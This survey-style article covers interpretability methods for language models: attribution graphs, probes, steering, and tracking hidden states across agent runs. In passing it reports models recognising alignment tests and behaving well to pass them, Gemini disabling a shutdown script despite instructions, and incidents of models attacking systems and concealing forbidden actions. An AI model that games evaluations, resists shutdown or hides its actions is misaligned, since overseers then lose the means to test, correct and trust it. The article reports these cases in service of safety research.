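# From single-feature attribution to tracking a language model's internal states across a whole task

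## Features, hidden states and tasks: what there is to track

Interpretability research studies what information a trained neural network holds and how the network turns that information into an output. For most of the field's history, researchers explained one output at a time, such as a word or an image label, by working out which parts of the input or the network had produced it. Language models now take on tasks that involve thousands of words of reasoning and dozens of actions, so anyone who asks why such a task went wrong has thousands of outputs to consider together.

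Some researchers have therefore begun to follow a model's internal states through the whole task. Process tracking means following a specified internal quantity, such as how strongly the model represents that someone is testing it, and checking how that quantity relates to what happens later. The check is as important as the tracking because almost any quantity inside a network will rise and fall over a long task.

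### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each cycle is called a forward pass.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. The network converts each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector is a running sum of the layers' contributions. The vector at one token position after one layer is called the hidden state, or the residual stream at that point. The final hidden state at the last position determines the scores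 for the next token.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds its activation (how strongly it fires) times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

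The first difficulty is the amount of data. A model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers in each hidden state produces 600,000 hidden states, or three billion numbers, over 10,000 tokens. Nobody can read that many, so a researcher has to choose which quantities to extract.

### Features

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons a poor choice of what to track. One neuron in an early image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as its own direction in the space of hidden states, and these directions overlap. A feature is a direction of this kind that stands for a concept a person can name.

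There are two common ways to find one. If the researcher already knows the concept and has labelled examples, a probe will do: a small classifier trained to read the property from hidden states. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each hidden state *h* as a sum of a few of them:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

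Here *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a dictionary direction, and each *f* is the activation of that feature, which is zero or positive. In the basic version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of the activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, so only a handful of the dictionary's many thousands of features are active at any one token. People, or other language models, then name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. The sum is approximate, and the error contains whatever the dictionary misses.

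### Attribution

An active feature need not have influenced the output. Attribution is a number saying how much an input, neuron or feature contributed to a given output, and the simplest formula for it multiplies activation by gradient:

contribution = *a* × ∂*y*/∂*a*

The output *y* is a single number, usually the score of one token. The gradient ∂*y*/∂*a* measures how fast that score rises as the activation *a* rises.

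Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is completing "The currency of France is the" and a feature for France has an activation of 3.0. If the gradient of the score for "euro" with respect to that feature is 0.4, the feature's contribution is 3.0 × 0.4 = 1.2. Turning the feature off should then lower the score by about 1.2, which would cut the odds of "euro" against all other tokens by a factor of about 3.3 if the other scores did not change. This estimate is approximate because the gradient describes a straight line, while the network's real response curves, so the true drop may be larger or smaller. The formula explains one score at one position, so the analyst also has to choose which score and position to use for *y*.

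### The agent's loop, and three meanings of time

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or command line, by a program that carries out the model's requests. An agent fixing a bug might write that the fault is probably in the code that reads dates, call a tool to open the file containing that code, receive the file's contents as an observation, and continue reasoning from there. Each cycle of reasoning, tool call and observation is a step, and a complete attempt at the task is a run, which papers often call a trajectory. The reasoning the model writes before it acts or answers is its chain of thought. The model's writing and the tools' output all go into one growing text, so the tokens from both have hidden states.

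The network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed during a run. Only the text and the stored results from earlier positions, which attention reads back, carry over from one token to the next. Each point in a plot of a feature's activation over a run therefore comes from a new hidden state, computed partly from earlier ones, rather than from a single variable that the network keeps updating.

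Papers use words like "dynamics" and "trajectory" for three different kinds of change. Within one forward pass, a hidden state changes from layer to layer. For example, the early layers might hold little more than the word "France", and the later ones something close to "euro". Over a run, the states change from token to token and step to step. Over training, the weights themselves change, and features form and drift. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, has a long chapter on this learning process. Process tracking is about change over a run. Change across layers also matters because a researcher must choose a layer to read, and because some reading methods use the differences between layers. Process tracking takes the finished model as given, so training is a separate subject.

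### From Elman's paths to single outputs and back

The idea of following hidden states is older than most of the field's tools. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman studied a small recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and feeds its hidden state back into itself at each word. He used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to trace the path of the hidden states from word to word. The path is literal because a recurrent network computes each state directly from the one before.

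According to Barez and colleagues, the success of deep learning in the 2010s led researchers to ask more static questions. Zeiler and Fergus showed in 2014 that the early layers of an image network detect edges and the deeper ones more complex patterns. Saliency maps marked the parts of an input that mattered most to a classification. In a small-scale form of process tracking, Karpathy and colleagues in 2015, and Li and colleagues a year later, inspected individual neurons in recurrent networks and found some that kept track of quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued a wide range of information present in hidden states, although a probe can find information that the network never uses.

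From 2020 the Circuits programme of Chris Olah and colleagues treated a network as a set of features joined by understandable algorithms. The question had also changed from why a model made a particular decision to how it solves a whole class of problems, a distinction Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) draw in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. To answer the second question, researchers reverse-engineer the network by breaking it into components, describing what each one does, and testing the descriptions. By mid-2024 SAEs could extract features from models with billions of parameters. In March 2025 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs, which link features into chains leading to one output, to explain how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers.

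Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, had already appeared in late 2024, and agents that act for many steps soon followed.

### Two laboratories change course

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were disappointed by the progress that they and others had made on complete reverse-engineering. More capable models had also made it possible to study new questions experimentally. Finally, most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, which involved large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought.

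Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 working on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately a dictionary of a given sparsity reconstructed hidden states. Reconstruction improved, but nobody could say how much a smaller error mattered. The team learned more from concrete tests. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this proved mostly false. SAEs were, however, good at uncovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team concluded that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. It now recommends starting from a task with a measurable result and trying the simplest methods first.

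When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped unexpectedly to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers then used steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states or subtracting one. When they subtracted the direction for "this is an evaluation", the rate rose to roughly 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

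In the other case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was acting as an agent, working through mathematics problems at a command line. It sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. Methods that look inside the network took a lot of compute on a model of that size, so the DeepMind team read the chain of thought instead. They guessed that the behavior came from confusion about which instruction took priority, and reworded the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority. After that, the model always complied. This is a good result that took little effort, but it depended on the written reasoning showing what was driving the action.

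In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had moved substantially towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was a concern that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models compute. Another was a series of incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey observed that investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Finding that out requires knowing the model's state at a particular moment in a run, which an explanation of the final output does not provide.

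Both laboratories still do basic science. Anthropic's new programme includes research on how models think and generalise, and Nanda and colleagues describe Lindsey's group as exploring freely and using objective tasks mainly as a final check.

### The case for continuing to reverse-engineer

The DeepMind team concedes that it cannot rule out success for the ambitious programme, given time and investment, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. A commenter under their post argued that important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton could hardly have predicted the effects of mechanics before developing it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum essay from 2026, argues that if every method must beat simpler ones that never look inside the model, the work that survives will be whatever improved the metric, whether or not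 it improved anyone's understanding. The team answers that researchers already lean towards what they find beautiful, so pushing them towards practical work does little harm. That answer depends on the field's present balance, which could change.

New evidence also suggests that the original programme was less hopeless than it seemed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) re-examines InceptionV1, the image network behind much of the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to produce that evidence, now thinks the field misread it. For instance, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were originally easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

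The essay makes a similar claim about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The essay calls itself a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the hypothesis little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because someone could know what makes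 each neuron fire without knowing how millions of them together produce a plan.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons picked out without labelled data detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. If single neurons are legible, a researcher tracking a process can record them directly at every token of a run. Otherwise, the researcher has to use a probe or an SAE for each measurement, and that tool's errors will affect the results.

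## What explaining a single output shows, and why it fails on a whole task

The fullest explanations of single outputs so far come from attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features active while a model processes a prompt. Its arrows show how much each feature contributed to the next, and the last arrows end at the token the model chose. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

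### Building the graph

The neurons in a model's MLPs are often hard to read, so the method begins by swapping them for features. It uses a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that takes the input of an MLP and uses a few features to predict its output. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer *k*:

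*a*ₖ = JumpReLU(*E*ₖ*x*ₖ)

*ŷ*ₖ = *D*₁ₖ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₖ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₖₖ*a*ₖ

*x*ₖ is the hidden state that the layer's features read, *a*ₖ is the list of their activations, and *ŷ*ₖ is the predicted MLP output. *E* and *D* are learned matrices. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. As with an SAE, training balances error against sparsity, with the error summed over all layers.

The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Errors of that size build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested a similar replacement for a small 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original model got right without being very confident. The replacement picked the same next token on only half of them.

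To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the predicted one as a separate error term. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each token position draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at the values the original model computed. The result, called the local replacement model, behaves identically to the original, but only on the given input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

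The arrow from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the weight

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the source's activation and *w*ₛₜ is the rate at which the target's input rises with it, counting every route through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream. This is the activation-times-gradient formula again, but it is no longer an estimate. The researchers have frozen or replaced everything that curves between one feature and the next, so the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input. Arrows can also start from the prompt's tokens and from the error terms.

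Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next job is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore each arrow's sign and rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature gets 70% of its input from "Dallas", and "say Austin" gets half of its input from "Texas". The path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" then has a strength of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Adding up paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on each other node:

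*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

*A* is now the table of rescaled arrows and *I* is the identity matrix. Pruning then removes nodes with little influence on the output from the graph. The default settings typically remove nine nodes in ten and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. On one prompt, 55 nodes remained. A person then groups features with related meanings into "supernodes" and draws the simplified diagram that appears in the paper.

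The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers set a group of features in the original model to a negative multiple of their usual activations and check whether later features and the output change as the arrows predict.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model could have done the same, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities.

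The graph contained both a two-step route and a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, which promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then jointly promoted "say Austin".

When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. For the most direct test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

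This is strong evidence that an intermediate step exists, because when the researchers changed the step, the answer changed to match. The model never wrote the word "Texas", so reading its output would not have revealed the step.

### What the graph leaves out, and what later work repaired

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Attention is a common reason for failure. Given a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt", Haiku writes "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier word "Sally", but that explains almost nothing, because the graph keeps attention patterns frozen and so cannot show why the model attended to that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but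 did not show how the model knew that B was right.

The error terms are a second gap. They have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so tracing stops wherever they dominate. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers could not trace the source of the model's refusal. The graphs also show only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature staying off. For example, recognising a famous name suppresses Haiku's features for being unable to answer.

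The replacement may also reach the right output by a different mechanism from the real model's. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect on the second feature of removing the first from the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably good one layer later but got much worse over many layers.

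Later work has gone furthest with attention. An attention head decides where to look by multiplying the hidden state at the current position with the one at each earlier position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write both hidden states as sums of features, which turns the head's score for an earlier position into a sum over pairs:

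score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*ᵢ *g*ⱼ (*d*ᵢᵀ *W* *d*ⱼ) + bias and error terms

The *f*ᵢ are feature activations at the current position, the *g*ⱼ are those at the earlier one, each *d* is a feature's direction, and *W* is a matrix belonging to the head. The pairs of features with the largest terms are the ones that drew the head's attention. In the Aunt Sally passage, one set of heads had added a feature marking "Sally" as an aunt's name, and other heads at the second "Aunt" attended to that feature. When the researchers removed it from the second set's input, Haiku gave generic aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice question, heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on the options, and moving that feature to another option changed Haiku's answer.

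The repair makes the arrows through MLPs inexact, because Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with SAEs to track which head carried what. Positions also compete for a head's attention, and the method does not automatically find the features that kept a head from attending elsewhere. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (February 2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token, and proposed another way to split attention scores into readable parts.

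Researchers can also change the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that made GPT-2, a small model from 2019, attend to far fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads, and computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. However, the explanation applies to the retrained model, so this method helps only people who are free to deploy that model.

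Progress on the error terms has been slower. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) introduces a transcoder that distributes its active features across layers as needed. Compared with a version that uses a fixed number per layer, it scored 0.04 higher on one measure of how much of a graph runs through features and 0.008 higher on another (both measures go up to 1). *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) questions what such scores measure. A replacement can match each MLP's output well but behave differently from the original when run as a whole, in which case it would not respond to interventions as the original does. The paper's subtitle, *Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise*, fits with recent evidence that single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the manual work of grouping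 features into supernodes.

### From one token to a run

All of these repairs improve the explanation of one token, though that explanation can include a plan the model made several words earlier. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the graph for the couplet's final word showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". Changing the same features at any other position had no effect on the final word. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

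A researcher could in principle draw a graph for every token of a run, but reading them all would take too long. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained analyst can usually understand the overall picture in a graph within one or two hours. At one hour each, the graphs for a run of 10,000 tokens would take about five working years to read, and many of them would cover tokens such as commas. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) automates the analysis. The method builds a graph for each step of a chain of thought, measures properties of the graph's structure, and trains a classifier to predict from them whether the step is correct. This assesses each step separately, so a researcher would still have to work out how a mistake in one step led to a failure in another.

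Automation could greatly reduce the time and labour these methods require. A more serious objection is that their logic may not apply to agents at all.

### Three assumptions

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a position paper by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, argues that successful work on circuits has relied on three assumptions.

The first is localizability, meaning that a few components and token positions within a single step are responsible for the behaviour. This holds for grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb depends on "keys", and a researcher can change that one word and see which attention heads respond. Attribution graphs depend on something similar, since pruning produces a readable diagram only if a small part of the graph accounts for most of the influence. But in an agent's run, a decision may draw on the task description, an error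 message from several steps back and the agent's own earlier guesses, and a researcher often has no good reason to suspect one of them more than the others.

Stationarity means that the situations being compared are alike. Activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run, works best when the two prompts differ in one controlled respect, as the Dallas and Oakland prompts do. Every action an agent takes lengthens the text and may change the environment, so steps 12 and 13 are not a closely matched pair. A mistake can also go unnoticed until many steps later. If an agent fixing a bug wrongly decides at step 3 that the fault is in the code that reads dates, it may make ten sensible edits to the wrong file before a test fails. An explanation of the output at step 13 would then correctly describe a model working competently from a false assumption.

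Finally, the closed-system assumption is that nothing outside the model matters. An agent may perform the same computation on a website before and after the site is updated, but succeed only one of those times. Methods limited to the model's internals cannot explain the difference.

How much each violated assumption matters depends on the question. The closed-system problem is the easiest to contain because the environment's replies enter the model as text. A researcher with a full record of the run can see those replies and hold them fixed while studying how the model responded. But no record of the model can explain why the website behaved as it did. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues' later paper on the same study, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), lists only localizability and stationarity.

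### Surface-level and trajectory-level failures

The position paper uses these assumptions to distinguish two types of failure. In a surface-level failure, the model writes the wrong thing at a particular place. For example, one agent, asked about attractions in Hong Kong, picked the right link but left a closing bracket out of its command. Recalling a wrong fact and giving a tool a malformed argument are also surface-level failures. These errors are visible in the text, and existing methods have traced several of them to particular components.

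In a trajectory-level failure, each action may be well formed, but the model decides to do the wrong thing. One agent had to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics for Portugal on espn.com. It searched Google for his Portugal statistics, clicked on his name and ended up on Wikipedia. Other failures build up over many steps, such as when an agent drifts away from its goal or continues with a plan after new evidence shows the plan is wrong.

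Aghzal and colleagues say that some failures will fall between the two types. Their own case study is one of these.

### A web agent that names missing page elements

The study concerns agents that try to use buttons and search boxes that do not exist. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers, working on live websites with tasks from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three previous steps and a list of the available actions, with an instruction in capitals not to use any others. The model wrote one sentence of thought and then an action, which the researchers counted as hallucinated if it was not on the list. They collected 300 episodes (runs of at most ten page interactions) with 2,071 actions, 32.6% of them hallucinated.

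In one episode, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of the car dealer CarMax. It tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the page had no such box available. Clicking the "Shop" link would have been a valid action. This was an example of the most common pattern, in which the model settled on a reasonable plan, such as searching, that the page did not support. The researchers also converted the hidden states at each layer into the words they made most likely. By the last seven layers, these had converged on words like "Search", "Find" and "Explore" in the hallucinated cases and on text from the page in the valid cases.

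To find which components were responsible for hallucinated actions, the researchers first multiplied the output of each MLP by ten, one layer at a time, and separately added noise to each attention head. Most of these changes had little effect on valid actions, and the hallucinations they did produce looked unlike the natural ones. For instance, amplifying the MLP in layer 15 turned a valid element name into "VAR-1" followed by a long string of zeros. The researchers then changed many components together. The best combination tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones.

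To find which part of the prompt was responsible when the model wrote "Search", the researchers blurred one part at a time with noise. Blurring the list of actions cut the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while blurring the task description cut it to 0.67, so the list clearly matters. Restoring the undamaged hidden state at layer 27 recovered up to 0.36 of the lost probability. This is weak evidence of where the choice arises, because layer 27 is the last layer and a state restored there can affect only the token predicted at that position. Restoring it is nearly the same as restoring the answer. In half of the valid steps in the later paper, the agent had already used the same page element earlier in the run. Blurring the list in those steps left its choice unchanged, because it could copy the element from its history.

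To get a failure they could compare with a matching success, Aghzal and colleagues removed the valid action that the model had chosen and ran the model again. Only 38% of removals produced a hallucination. In the other 62%, according to their project page, the model chose a different valid action. One step later, the model chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and the pages it had reached in the two runs shared about half of their words.

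**Can the failure be read from hidden states?** Here the results were much better. A probe that read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted whether the coming action would be hallucinated with an AUC of 0.80. Probes did better still at the point where the model begins to name the page element. The team then turned the probe at that point into a steering vector:

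*v* = −(*w*/*σ*) / ‖*w*/*σ*‖

Here, *w* stands for the probe's weights, *σ* is how much each number in the hidden state normally varies, and the minus sign points the vector towards valid actions. Adding 40 times this vector at layer 17 fixed 85% of hallucinated actions and broke 7% of valid ones.

| Intervention | Hallucinated actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of heads and MLPs | 8.9% | 2.4% |
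| Ten most influential heads and three MLPs | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Steering at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Steering where the element's name begins | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| The same vector, with the list in another format | 58.1% | 7.0% |

If these rates held for all the actions in the study, the best combination of components would lower hallucinations per 1,000 actions from 326 to about 313, and steering would lower them to about 95. But steering too strongly broke valid actions, 30% of them at 60 times the vector and nearly all of them at 80 times.

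For the last row of the table, the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a standard data format. The probes became much less accurate, and steering fixed 58% of hallucinations. The vector evidently encoded something about the format as well as the tendency to hallucinate. The size of the drop in steering's success rate is uncertain because the test was small. The published percentages match 35 fixed cases out of 41 in the original format and 18 out of 31 in the new one, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from under 10 percentage points to nearly 50.

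The researchers also tried an SAE with 131,072 features that others had trained on this model. The ten features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. They think this is because SAEs trained on ordinary text lack features for things like committing to a plan. But they tried only one SAE, at the last layer, where hidden states are closest to the next word, so this is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

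### Does the study show a process?

Aghzal and colleagues describe several of these results as failures that develop over time. They say the probe shows that the model is committed to a hallucinated action before it starts writing, and that context from earlier steps may have influenced this commitment. But every experiment on the model's internals covers one action at a time. The probes pool actions from all steps and never follow one agent from step to step. The interval between the end of the prompt and the name of the page element is a few dozen tokens within a single step.

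The probe's early success may also have a simpler explanation. Some pages make a hallucination likely, such as one without a search box when the task calls for searching, and a probe could learn to recognise those pages from the hidden state before the model's output was determined. The steering results give this explanation some support. The direction found at the end of the prompt fixed at most 41.5% of failures, half as many as the one found where the element's name begins, which suggests that much was still undetermined when the model started to write.

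The study does show that many components contribute to the hallucination. There could still be a simple way to control it, since dozens of heads and MLPs can all write to the same direction in the residual stream. As the study notes, the success of steering leaves open which components and inputs drive the effect. This is not a problem for process tracking, which needs a readable state at each step but not a list of the parts that produced it.

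The evidence on matched pairs is weaker than it looks. Removing an action caused a hallucination in 38% of cases, and each of these cases provides the kind of pair that activation patching requires, two prompts that differ by one item in a list and lead to different outcomes. These pairs can't be used to compare later steps, because the runs soon diverge, but they could show how the failure arises within the step. The later steps also show no steady build-up of errors. Compared with the original runs, the hallucination rate in the altered runs was 8.5 percentage points lower at the next step, 6.7 points lower at the one after, and 12.1 points higher at the third.

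The agent's copying of element names from its own history comes closest to showing a process, because a later step uses what an earlier one supplied. But this result concerns valid actions, not hallucinations, and the names pass between steps through the written text. Showing that a hallucination develops over several steps would require finding an internal state at an earlier step that predicts the hallucination better than the current page and prompt do, then changing that state and checking whether the later action changes.

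The failure is hard to classify under the study's own definitions. It is trajectory-level because the plan is wrong, but it is also surface-level because a program could detect every case in the output by comparing the action with the list. Such a program would not make the agent competent. Steering may not either, because the study counts an action as fixed when it appears in the list, whether or not it helps with the task.

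### Three objections

In their position paper, Aghzal and colleagues answer three objections to their programme, one of which is that existing causal methods would work on agents if researchers applied them more carefully. They accept that careful work gives partial insight, as theirs did, but reply that testing components one by one becomes intractable when many contribute to the same behaviour, and that comparisons break down as more things vary. Their study supports this for single components, but it provides less evidence about methods built for distributed computation, such as attribution graphs, which they did not try. They acknowledge that they used only some of the available tools, on one model and one kind of task.

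There are two arguments against those who say that testing behaviour is enough. The first is that tests show when an agent fails but not why. The second is that tests may miss rare but serious failures. If researchers knew how a model commits to a plan, they could watch for a bad commitment before the agent acted on it. The first argument is sound, although explaining a failure does not always require internal access, as the case of Gemini's shutdown script showed. *From Features to Actions* (2026) likewise looks for explanations in the record of an agent's steps rather than in the model's internals. The second argument is weaker, at least for probes. The web study's probe was trained on several hundred labelled hallucinations, and nobody has that many examples of a failure too rare to show up in testing.

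The remaining objection is that better training will remove these failures. Aghzal and colleagues agree that it will reduce them, but warn that training on observed failures without knowing their cause can do damage elsewhere. For example, models trained to write insecure code have become misaligned in unrelated situations, and training on harmless data has weakened safety behaviour. These examples show that training needs checking, but the checks could be behavioural. Aghzal and colleagues also say that knowing the responsible components would allow more precise training, but their own study failed to find a small set of components to target. They did not test whether ordinary training would have fixed the web agent with fewer resources than steering.

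### When explaining one output is enough

A workable rule is to explain a single output when correcting it alone would make the run succeed and the model's context already contained everything needed to get it right. Investigators can apply this rule by keeping the run unchanged up to the point where the failure appears, correcting the output by hand, and letting the agent continue from there several times, because sampling is partly random. If the task now usually succeeds, the explanation can be limited to that step, however many components took part. If it still fails, or if the output was a sensible response to an earlier mistake, the cause is probably earlier in the run or in the environment.

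The missing bracket in the Hong Kong task clearly passes the test. The CarMax failure may pass too. If clicking "Shop" puts the agent back on course, the researcher only needs to explain why it wrote the token "Search" at that moment. In the Ronaldo task, correcting the final click may not help if the search results contain nothing from ESPN. Adding the site's name to the search query might help, in which case the researcher should explain the query, which came two steps before anyone noticed a problem. If an agent gradually loses track of its goal over forty steps, there may be no single output whose correction would fix the task, and then the researcher has to follow the agent's internal state.

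## Recording a run and reading one property at every step

The simplest way to follow an agent's internal state is to pick one yes-or-no property, such as whether the program it is editing passes its tests, and train a probe to estimate that property from the hidden state at every step of a run. This gives a curve of probabilities that a researcher can compare with the record of the agent's actions. The mathematics is easy, and most mistakes come from the choices made before it.

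### Choosing a property and a clock

A person or a program must be able to determine the property without looking inside the model, because otherwise nobody could check the probe. For example, a researcher can label whether code passes a test suite by saving a copy of the code after each edit and running the tests on every copy. To label whether an agent is "confused", someone first has to decide what behaviour counts as confusion.

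The next choice is the unit of time. Hidden states exist at every token, but test results change only when the agent edits something, so all the tokens between two edits share a label. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) uses one vector per step, taken from the step's last token, where the model has read everything up to that point. Reasoning without tools has no such steps, so researchers divide the text in other ways. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) splits it into chunks that each lead to an intermediate answer and labels each chunk by whether that answer is right. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) measures time in tenths of the finished solution.

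Dividing runs into tenths makes it easy to compare solutions of different lengths, but a run's length isn't known until it ends. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects one failure predictor that used only the agent's visible behaviour. Its AUC was 0.63 a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns at about the same depth. The run's final length alone gave 0.61, so much of the first score came from information that isn't available during the run. Counting steps or tokens from the beginning is safer.

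The researcher also has to choose which layers to record. Nobody can tell in advance which layer a property will be easiest to read from, so researchers usually record a few layers spread through the network, train a separate probe on each, and compare the results.

### What it costs to store a run

Take a run of 36,000 tokens on a model with 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, at 2 bytes per number. One layer takes

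36,000 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 147 MB

and 40 layers take 5.9 GB. A thousand such runs would nearly fill a 6 TB disk.

Recording five layers instead of 40, and every fifth token instead of all of them, brings the recording back down to 147 MB. The researcher can also skip the text returned by tools and keep only the tokens the model wrote. Skipping tokens loses little information if the property changes slowly, as test results do, but it is a bad idea if the researcher wants to find the word at which the model settled on a plan.

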